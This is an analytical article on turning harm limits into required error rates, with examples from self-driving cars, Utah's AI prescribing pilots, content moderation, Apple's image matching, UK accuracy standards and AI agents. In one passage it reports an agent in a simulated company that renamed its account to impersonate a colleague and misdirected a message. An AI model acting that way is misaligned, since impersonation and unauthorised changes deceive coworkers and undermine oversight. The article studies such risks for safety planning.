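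Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a record without failures predicts little. If we have watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, we can give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20%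 would take 8.8 billion miles.

This argument applies only partly to text-based AI, because a company can put three million prompts to a language model far faster than it can drive 275 million miles. Recognising the failures is harder. If a person needs a minute to judge each answer, three million answers take 50,000 hours. An automated judge is faster but makes mistakes, and missing half of all failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate. The prompts also have to resemble what users will type, including dangerous questions they haven't thought of yet.

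### Evidence from outside the test

The strict numbers are calculated as if the test were the only evidence. Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them cautiously include that knowledge in the calculation. Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

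In one version, a team states its confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits this statement, which is that the rate is exactly ε if the team is right and just above the limit L if it is wrong. After n clean trials, the team's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ)

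Take a limit of 2×10⁻⁴ and let ε be a tenth of it.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior evidence helps only when it is strong. A team that starts out 50% confident that the limit is met needs slightly more trials than the rule of three requires, and one that starts at 95% needs none. A company could therefore avoid testing just by being confident, so the argument shifts to where that confidence comes from. Dong and colleagues say that their earlier work showed how to combine such prior knowledge with road tests but didn't discuss where to obtain it. They now propose obtaining it from robustness, by checking how often small changes to an input change the classifier's answer and taking account of how common such inputs are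 in use. This assumes that inputs close to each other have the same right answer and that the team knows the operational profile.

Developers can also test more heavily where failures are likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is badly faded, and the detector misses 10% of faded signs and no others. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000. In a random test of 10,000 approaches, the developers would expect ten faded signs and one miss. If they tested 1,000 faded signs instead, they would see about 100 misses, enough to estimate that the miss rate for faded signs is close to 10%. They could then multiply that rate by the share of signs that are faded to estimate the overall miss rate.

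In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around a self-driving car, then weighted the crashes by how often such manoeuvres happen in ordinary traffic. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

All such methods depend on knowing how often the dangerous conditions really occur. If one sign in 200 is faded, the detector's miss rate is 5 in 10,000, which is over the limit, and no number of tests on faded signs would reveal this. The methods also don't cover conditions that nobody thought to include. The developers would still need 30,000 approaches without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the signs they believe to be easy.

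Researchers have started to adapt these ideas to language models, which choose their words partly at random. A model that answers a dangerous question safely in a test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it harmfully, and researchers can estimate that chance without waiting for the harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated it for each query in a test set. They found that the highest chances rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a deployment with up to 1,000 times as many queries.

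The extrapolation assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the most dangerous ones continue the trend seen in testing. Neither assumption holds if attackers search for weak points or if a new kind of use appears after release. A thousandfold extension is still very valuable because it would let 3,000 well-chosen queries stand in for three million, although the result would be a forecast without the guarantee of a confidence bound.

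*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares several ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. On small models, searching for inputs that produce the output and correcting the estimate for that search worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Both methods worked better than ordinary sampling, which almost never finds such rare outputs. However, the researchers defined the input distribution themselves, and a deployer doesn't know the distribution of what users will type.

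### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for a solid comparison over that distance. But at the average American rate in Kalra and Paddock's paper, there would be only about three deaths with human drivers, too few to measure a reduction with any precision.

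On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but city rides continued at more than half a million a week. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

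The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction. Suppose freeway closures make up one mile in 10,000, and the cars crash there 100 times as often as human drivers do on average. This would lower the overall reduction by one percentage point, to 81%. The record also could not have shown that the cars were safe in closures. Closures would account for 27,000 of the 270 million miles, and even if the cars had no crashes in those miles, the upper bound on their crash rate in closures would be one per 9,000 miles.

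Several cars made the same mistake, a common-cause failure in a fleet that runs the same software. A company that wants to rule out a specific hazard has to test for it separately, and closures are easy to stage. But judging the taxis by the closures alone would be a mistake. If the 82% figure is right, replacing the taxis with human drivers on city streets would lead to more than five times as many injury crashes.

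### Staged release and Utah's acne pilot

When a test can't cover everything, a deployer can release the system in progressively larger stages and use the results of each stage to decide on the next. If n cases have passed without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ n, and at that rate m more cases would produce 3 × m ÷ n errors. A new stage as large as all the cases so far could produce three errors at the upper bound, and one five times as large could produce 15. Those responsible can decide how many errors they would accept and size the stage accordingly.

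Utah began a release of this kind in October 2026, when it let an AI system from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
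| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number given | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different review intervals, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

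No errors in the first 100 cases would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3%, and none in 500 would put it at about 0.6%. Five hundred cases are enough to support a limit of 1% on a mild harm such as temporary skin irritation. They are far too few for a serious harm, because a rate of 0.6% would harm 60 of every 10,000 users. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

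Nolla Health's criteria for moving to the next stage include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. As reported, the 95% is an observed rate. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, although the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. If physicians disagreed with a system 8% of the time, it would still have about an 18% chance of meeting the criterion on 100 cases. To show at least 95% agreement with 95% confidence, the system could have at most one disagreement in the first 100 cases, or 16 in 500. The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations so far. If the true figure is 96%, the system has a 79% chance of meeting the criterion in the first stage.

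Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of harm. Two good dermatologists may choose different creams, and a physician who has already seen the system's recommendation may approve it even if it is poor. The criterion of no serious adverse events is closer to a harm limit, but in the first stage it tests the system and two physicians together. The physicians' review should stop most bad prescriptions, so a first stage without serious adverse events doesn't show what will happen once the system prescribes alone. Four weeks may also be too short for some side effects to appear.

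The criteria have some legal force. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must follow the attached safety protocol, and changes to it need the written consent of all parties. The company also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. The agreement states that it isn't an endorsement of the technology.

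Prior evidence about acne treatment is a better argument for the pilot's safety than the counts are. The system chooses from a list of topical treatments approved in advance, for adults without severe acne, and the company calls acne treatment "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". Conservative Bayesian methods use this kind of evidence, and it is probably strong for the creams. It is weaker for the system's ability to notice that a spot in a photograph isn't acne. A deployer who relies on it should set a separate limit for that error and test the system on photographs of other skin conditions.

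Seen this way, the first stage is mainly a chance to stop early. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues design diagnostic studies on the same principle. Researchers check the results after perhaps a fifth of the patients and abandon the study if the test is clearly failing, but they never declare success at that check. In one invented example, a test needs 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. At the first check it has 89% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the study continues because both figures are above the cut-offs for stopping. By the end, the test has 82% sensitivity and 77% specificity and fails to meet either requirement.

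Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, relied on similar numbers. Company data showed that the system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, and state officials said the data helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). The four mismatches put the upper bound on the mismatch rate at about 1.8%. Planning urgent care treatment is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges.

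The Doctronic pilot tests each class of drug separately, which is worth copying. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class before the system may renew drugs in that class on its own. If they find no errors in those 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%, so a problem with one type of drug isn't missed because the average across all drugs is good.

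Both pilots end up reviewing about a tenth of prescriptions, which is a slow way to find rare errors. If the acne system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would contain no errors in more than a third of months. If 1 in 1,000 were wrong, the physicians would expect to find one error every ten months in a pilot that lasts twelve months.

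## Managing errors at high volume in content moderation

A small pilot like Utah's can take months to reveal a rare error. Large social networks, by contrast, make so many decisions that even a tiny error rate leads to a huge number of mistakes. Nearly all the posts they check are harmless, so most of those mistakes can easily fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

### A billion posts

Suppose a platform checks a billion posts a month. Half a million of them (0.05%) break its rules, and the rest are lawful and should stay up. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the platform removes everything the classifier flags.

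| | Violating | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 450,000 | 999,500 | 1,449,500 |
| Left up | 50,000 | 998,500,500 | 998,550,500 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of posts correctly, but its precision is only 31%, so more than two in three removals are mistakes. Lawful posts outnumber violating ones by about 2,000 to one, so a false positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about two wrongful removals for every violating post on the platform.

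The highest false positive rate that still gives a chosen precision is:

sensitivity × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For a precision of 95%, this comes to about 2.4×10⁻⁵, or one lawful post in 42,000. Wrongful removals then fall from about a million a month to 23,700. The requirement changes quickly with the base rate:

| Share of posts that violate | Precision at a false positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate needed for 95% precision |
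|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.05% | 31% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 0.005% | 4% | 1 in 420,000 |

Precision falls when violations become rarer. If they drop to 0.005% of posts, 96% of removals are mistakes, although the number of mistakes has hardly changed. If violations rise to 0.5%, the platform can wrongly remove 237,000 posts a month and still have a precision of 95%. A platform that wants to limit harm to its users therefore needs a cap on the number of wrongful removals as well as a target for precision.

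Besides raising the decision threshold, the platform can have people check the flagged posts before it removes them. At a minute per post, that takes about 24,000 hours a month, or 150 full-time reviewers. If they confirm 95% of the violating posts and wrongly confirm 2% of the lawful ones, precision rises to 95.5% and overall sensitivity falls to 85.5%. But the reviewers may make the same errors as the classifier, for example on a joke, because both lack the post's context. If reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of the lawful posts instead of 2%, precision reaches only 81%.

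The platform can measure precision easily by having experts re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals, which is enough to estimate a precision of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Misses are much harder to count because only one in 20,000 of the posts left up breaks the rules, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about five.

### Error budgets

Companies that run websites have long had to decide how many failures to accept. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), written by Google engineers, describes a method that starts from a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so a service that receives ten million requests in that time may fail on 10,000 of them.

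The team tracks the burn rate, the speed at which failures use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10 it lasts three. The team also agrees in advance what to do when the budget runs out, which is usually that developers stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the service meets its target again. This settles a standing argument between developers, who want to release quickly, and the engineers who keep the service running.

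The same arithmetic works for moderation. Suppose the platform in the example allows 30,000 wrongful removals and 60,000 missed violations a month. With a precision of 95% and a sensitivity of 90%, it makes 23,700 wrongful removals and misses 50,000 violations, so it is within both budgets. Then an update raises the false positive rate to one in 10,000, which results in nearly 100,000 wrongful removals a month. The burn rate is now 3.3, and the monthly budget for wrongful removals runs out after nine days.

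The budget has to serve a different purpose, though, when each error wrongs a person. Google's engineers treat an unused budget as room to take risks, which is reasonable when a failure means that someone has to reload a page. A platform shouldn't treat the 6,300 wrongful removals left in its budget as room to take risks. It should avoid more mistakes wherever it can do so at little expense, as the ALARP principle requires of risks below HSE's upper limit. Someone who loses an account still needs an explanation and a way to get it back, however few others lose theirs.

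Missed violations and wrongful removals also need separate budgets, because they harm different people. With a pooled budget of 90,000 errors, the platform could miss 85,000 violations and wrongly remove 5,000 posts and still be within budget, despite missing 25,000 more violations than it meant to allow. More serious errors need their own budgets too, because reporting an innocent person to the police does far more harm than deleting a joke, though both are false positives.

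Stopping new releases is often the wrong response in moderation, because it leaves the faulty classifier in place. If wrongful removals exceed their budget, the platform can go back to the previous version and re-examine what the new one removed. If missed violations exceed theirs, it can lower the threshold or limit how widely suspicious posts spread until someone reviews them. If both budgets run out, the platform needs a better classifier or more reviewers, because moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

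Web servers record most of their own failures, but a classifier can't detect which of its removals were wrong, so the platform has to keep sampling removals. If experts re-examine 500 removals a day, they should find about 25 mistakes before the update and about 90 after it. One day's sample would reveal the problem well before the budget ran out.

### Apple's limit of one in a trillion

The clearest published example of deriving an error rate from a limit on harm is a system that Apple (2021) designed to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Software on the user's device would compute a fingerprint of each photo, called a NeuralHash, which was meant to survive resizing and cropping. The software would then compare it with the fingerprints of images that child safety organisations had already identified. Encryption would prevent Apple from learning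 about any matches until the number in an account reached a threshold. Apple would then check the matching images using a second, independent fingerprint, and have people review them, before disabling the account and reporting its owner.

Apple required the system to have less than a one in a trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. If a billion accounts were each at that limit, the chance of at least one wrong flag among them would be about one in 1,000.

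To find the error rate for single images, Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the database and got three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. This is about 33 times the observed rate, though Apple describes the margin as two orders of magnitude. The margin is still generous, since the 95% upper confidence bound for three errors in 100 million is about eight in 100 million. Apple also assumed that every library was larger than the largest one in existence, and arrived at a threshold of 30 matches.

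The number of false matches in a library follows a Poisson distribution if the errors are independent. (For rare errors, this gives nearly the same result as the binomial formula for the aircraft sign detector.) If λ is the expected number of false matches, the chance of at least 30 is:

P(30 or more) = Σ e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!, summed from k = 30 upwards

At a false match rate of one in a million, a library of 5.7 million photos has a λ of 5.7, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.7 in a trillion. At 5.8 million photos, the probability is just over one in a trillion. So the threshold of 30 meets the limit for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos, and a far lower threshold would meet it for smaller libraries.

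| Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Matches needed to stay below one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 1 million | 1 | 15 |
| 5.7 million | 5.7 | 30 |

Requiring several matches lets Apple reduce an error rate of one in a million per image to one in a trillion per account. The weak point is the assumption that errors on different images are independent, as it was for the sign detector's twelve images. People often take many nearly identical photos of one scene, and if one falsely matches the database, the others may well match too.

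Suppose a library of 10,000 photos consists of bursts of ten, and each burst matches or fails to match as a whole. Three false matches are then enough to reach 30, and the chance of that is about 170 times the limit. A burst of 30 photos would need only one false match. If each of a billion users had a single burst of 30, the system would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them at the assumed error rate, or about 30 at the rate Apple measured. (This supposes that the system counts near-identical photos separately. Counting each burst once would remove the problem.)

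Some kinds of photo may also produce false matches more often than others. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos, and that a general method for comparing images needn't treat all images alike. Apple tested about 500,000 pornographic images, which seem more likely to cause confusion, and found no false matches. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false-match rate of up to six in a million, six times what Apple assumed. At that rate the threshold would still meet the limit for libraries of up to about 960,000 photos, so correlated images seem the more serious concern.

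The second fingerprint and the reviewers provide protection that the one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't include. A reviewer who sees 30 photos of somebody's garden won't report the owner to the authorities, although a stranger will have seen low-resolution copies of private photos. Apple included the second fingerprint mainly to stop deliberate attacks, in which someone alters harmless pictures so that they match. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made unrelated images with the same fingerprint.

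A high threshold also means more misses. The computer scientist David Forsyth examined the design and Apple's test results in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021). He calls the miss rate for single images "moderate" but thinks the system would almost certainly detect anyone who stored many known images. If it missed 20% of known images, someone with 100 of them would almost certainly reach the threshold of 30 matches, and someone with 40 would reach it 84% of the time. Someone with 29 would never reach it, and new images wouldn't match anything.

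Apple never launched the system. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared governments could use it for mass surveillance. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance. The calculation covered only the harm of falsely accusing an innocent user, but the strongest objections concerned deliberate misuse, which a lower false positive rate would not prevent.

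### What platforms report

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content. The estimates come from samples of viewed content that reviewers label. Because a missed post with a million views counts far more than one with few views, prevalence is a better measure of harm than the number of missed posts. But prevalence covers only what remains after moderation, so it is lower than the base rate in the content that the classifiers screen, and it doesn't include wrongful removals.

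Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. That implies a precision of 80% to 90%, or 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes for every million removals.

Kaplan announced that Meta's systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post. Automated searches would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them. This broadly follows the logic of the treatment threshold, since missing a terrorist video does more harm than missing an insult. But people who are bullied may have to see and report the abuse before Meta acts.

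According to Meta, its moderation mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Graphic violence rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta called both increases small, but graphic violence's share of views grew by nearly 40%.

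The number of mistaken removals can also fall simply because a platform removes less. If it stopped half of its removals at random, it would halve its mistaken removals without judging content any better. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, would stay the same. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

Appeals are a cheaper source of evidence about mistakes, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 removals are wrong. If 30% of the people affected by wrong removals appeal, compared with 3% of those whose posts did break the rules, there will be 5,700 appeals. If reviewers then reverse 80% of the wrong removals appealed and 5% of the correct ones, they will reverse 2,535 in all. The platform could report that it reversed 44% of appealed removals or 2.5% of all removals, and neither figure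 is close to the true error rate of 10%. Making appeals harder to file would lower the second figure further. Appeals are essential for correcting mistakes, but a random sample of removals gives a much better estimate of the error rate.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, along with the number of complaints they receive and decisions they reverse. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language, so that readers can see if a tool works badly in one language despite a good average.

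The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. Readers also need to know what a reported error rate is a percentage of. The classifier in the billion-post example makes errors on 0.1% of all posts, but 69% of its removals are wrong. Both figures are correct, but a platform that published only the first would give a very misleading impression of how reliable its removals are.

### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

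Britain has gone further by requiring software to meet accuracy standards before the state can force a company to use it. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice that orders a platform or search engine to use particular software to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. For abuse content, the order can cover private messages. The software must first be accredited against minimum standards of accuracy, which the government published on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*.

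The government acted on advice from Ofcom, which had released a draft of the standards in May. The draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) describes an audit with four parts: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each part has several objectives, and developers answer questions about each objective. An answer earns five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is inadequate or misleading. The points are then converted to scores out of 100. A product needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each of the four parts and 60 overall. (The last requirement is redundant, because the overall score is a weighted average of four scores that must each be at least 60.)

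These scores measure the evidence, and the draft sets no ceiling on error rates. Ofcom also published sample questions, including five on performance metrics. A product could score 80 on those five by earning full marks on four and zero on the other. Developers must report the false positive rate, and full marks require independent verification and large, diverse tests. But no particular rate earns or loses points, so a very well documented product with a precision of 31% could in principle pass.

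Ofcom's main reason is that nobody knows at the accreditation stage which service will use the product. That is a good argument against setting a single false positive rate for all services. A rate of one in 2,100 gives 95% precision where 1% of content violates, but where only 0.005% does, more than 90% of flags would be wrong. Ofcom plans to consider the false positive rate again before it issues a notice, and may commission tests of whether the product suits the platform.

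Ofcom had also considered testing the products independently. Its 2024 consultation listed measures for which it would have calculated benchmark thresholds. Ofcom decided against this, partly because of the cost to itself and to developers, which might have deterred developers from applying. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that legal and technical concerns also contributed to the decision, and that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing only "for now". Ofcom also didn't want to prescribe a test dataset for developers to use themselves, because it could not easily check whether they had run the tests honestly.

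The National Crime Agency had asked for test sets with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal content. The ratio greatly affects some measures, such as precision. On a test set in which half the posts are violations, the classifier from the billion-post example has a precision of 99.9% instead of 31%. Ofcom declined to fix a ratio, but it made the false positive rate compulsory, which helps because that rate doesn't depend on the ratio.

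The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also demanded the compulsory reporting. In its response to the 2024 consultation, *The Information Commissioner’s response to Ofcom’s Consultation on Technology Notices*, the ICO warned that a paper-based audit could favour products with "well-documented but suboptimal performance". It also objected to leaving accuracy to be considered only when Ofcom issues a notice. As the ICO understood the law, Ofcom can require a platform to use an accredited product without any further mandatory check of its accuracy. Ofcom's guidance sets out what it expects to consider, but this protects users less than a requirement would.

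Other critics want a numerical limit on errors. A post on the blog b2fxxx (2025) warns that scanning systems could flood the police with false reports. AVPA, a trade body for companies that check users' ages, made a similar complaint about Ofcom's rules on age checks. It expected a "race to the bottom" if the rules set no maximum false positive rate, since less accurate products are generally cheaper. AVPA's members have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the incentive it describes is real.

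Under separate Ofcom proposals, platforms would choose and configure their own detection tools. In SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), the lawyer Graham Smith asks how anyone can judge whether the interference with free speech is proportionate when Ofcom sets no acceptable level of false positives. Two similar platforms could reach completely different answers, and users couldn't predict which of their posts might disappear. Smith concedes that Ofcom's position is difficult, because it must also avoid rules that are too specific to one technology. Even so, in November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced that sites and apps must introduce more robust measures against such material.

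With a harm limit, Ofcom could keep its flexible standards and still set a number for each notice. Suppose a service carries ten billion lawful private messages a month, and Ofcom decides that software may wrongly flag at most 1,000 of them. The false positive rate can then be at most one in ten million. By the rule of three, a developer could show this by testing the software on 30 million lawful messages and getting no false matches. Apple's test of NeuralHash was large enough to meet that standard, even with three false matches. Meeting it would be much harder for a classifier that looks for new images or grooming, because people would have to label millions of test messages almost perfectly. Ofcom could still require such a classifier, but it would have to openly accept more wrongful flags or require human review of everything the classifier flags.

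## Setting limits for AI agents that take actions

A moderation classifier makes the same kind of decision every time, so a few limits can cover it. An agent may read a file, change a database and email a customer within a minute, and a mistake in each does a different amount of harm. An organisation that runs agents therefore needs a limit for each kind of action. It can get from there to the required accuracy in six steps:

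1. List the actions the agents can take. Sort them by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo it and whether it could harm outsiders.
2. Set a harm limit for each group of actions.
3. Count how often the agents take each kind of action.
4. Divide each limit among the model, automatic checks, human approval and recovery.
5. Calculate the highest failure rate that each of these can have, and test it.
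6. Decide which actions always need a person's approval.

### Sorting actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Actions that only read | Looking up an order |
| R1 | Changes that the agent's user can reverse exactly | Editing a file that has a saved copy |
| R2 | Changes that the user can reverse apart from a small, acceptable difference | Cancelling a booking for a small fee |
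| R3 | Destructive changes inside the organisation's own systems | Deleting records that have no backup |
| R4 | Disclosure to outsiders, and any action the system doesn't recognise | Emailing a customer |

An action can be reversed exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last condition, because people may already have read it. Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy of a file erased work that someone else had added after the agent's edit.

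The classes depend heavily on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, but when one of them reviewed a sample of 148, the reviewer agreed with only 75 of the ratings and put 67 tools in a higher class. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested. When a tool's class is in doubt, the higher class is the safer choice.

Reversibility also has to be assessed separately from severity. An agent can't unsend an email with a typo, but the typo does no harm. Staff can restore a hospital's appointment system from a backup, but patients may miss treatment in the meantime. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by whether they can be reversed, whether they affect another party, and whether they give someone lasting access. Its top grade is for sequences of actions that get steadily worse, such as copying data out of a system and then deleting the original.

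Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of them. Reading a customer database does no harm until the agent emails the contents to someone. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore reclassifies as R4 any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

Outsiders never agreed to the risk, so they need a separate limit on harm to them and a way to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent software to get a record corrected.

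### How errors add up over a task

A limit may apply to a whole task, which can take an agent hundreds of steps. If each step independently has a chance p of a harmful error, the chance of at least one in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

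To keep the risk of a 100-step task at 1%, the error rate per step can be at most about 1 in 10,000. An organisation can also turn the formula round and cap the number of steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a version that allows for tasks that end early:

largest number of steps = ln(1 − ε × h ÷ e) ÷ ln(1 − h)

Here ε is the highest acceptable risk of harm per task, e is the chance of the harmful event at each step, and h is the total chance that the task ends at that step, through harm or otherwise. If e is 1 in 10,000 and only harm ends the task, an ε of 1% allows 100 steps. If the task also has a 0.5% chance of ending safely at each step, it allows 139 steps. If that chance is 1%, the total risk of harm never reaches ε, so no cap on steps is necessary.

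The number of steps should include only those that could cause the harm in question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

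For a yearly limit, the expected number of errors is the number of relevant actions in a year times the average error rate. This holds even if errors cluster in a few tasks, so the compounding formula isn't necessary. The average has to come from real tasks, since an agent may do worse on a step in the middle of a long task than on the same step in isolation.

### When the formula fails

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 related subtasks. The formula predicted from the success rates on single subtasks that the models would complete 41% of the chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which didn't recheck every earlier subtask. But models that completed the early subtasks in a chain also tended to complete the later ones, so failures were concentrated in fewer chains.

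The formula also leaves out an agent's ability to correct its mistakes. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, an agent has a 3% chance of a slip at each step, and an uncorrected slip has a 5% chance per step of becoming a permanent failure. About 5% of 100-step runs contain no slips. About 11% of runs avoid permanent failure if the agent never corrects its slips, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of correcting a slip.

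Recovering later in a task doesn't help with harm that nobody can undo. An agent that sends a customer's data to the wrong address may notice, resend it to the right one and finish the task successfully, but the first recipient still has the data. For irreversible harm, the compounding formula must therefore use the rate of harmful actions, including those in tasks that succeed.

A task success rate doesn't measure how often an agent takes harmful actions, so the organisation has to count those directly. Wan and colleagues excluded tasks that no model passed and found that in 77% of the remaining failed 20-subtask runs, the agent had left the data in the correct state and only got its final answer wrong. An agent can also be designed to fail harmlessly. One that completes 90% of its tasks and asks for help with the rest may be much safer than one that completes 99% and pays the wrong supplier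 in the other 1%.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation's agents take 500,000 actions a day. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 agent actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that share, the agents take 4,000 irreversible actions a day, or 1.46 million a year. If those responsible accept one serious loss a year, and any wrong irreversible action could cause one, the allowed rate is:

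1 ÷ 1,460,000 ≈ 7×10⁻⁷ per irreversible action

Suppose the model gets one irreversible action in 1,000 wrong, which is 1,460 errors a year. The other three layers must then stop all but one of them. Chemical plants use the same calculation for their layers of protection.

| Layer | Share of errors that get past it | Errors left per year | Errors left if the approver misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
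| Model alone | – | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| Automatic check | 10% | 146 | 146 |
| Human approval | 10% | 14.6 | 73 |
| Recovery | 5% | 0.73 | 3.65 |

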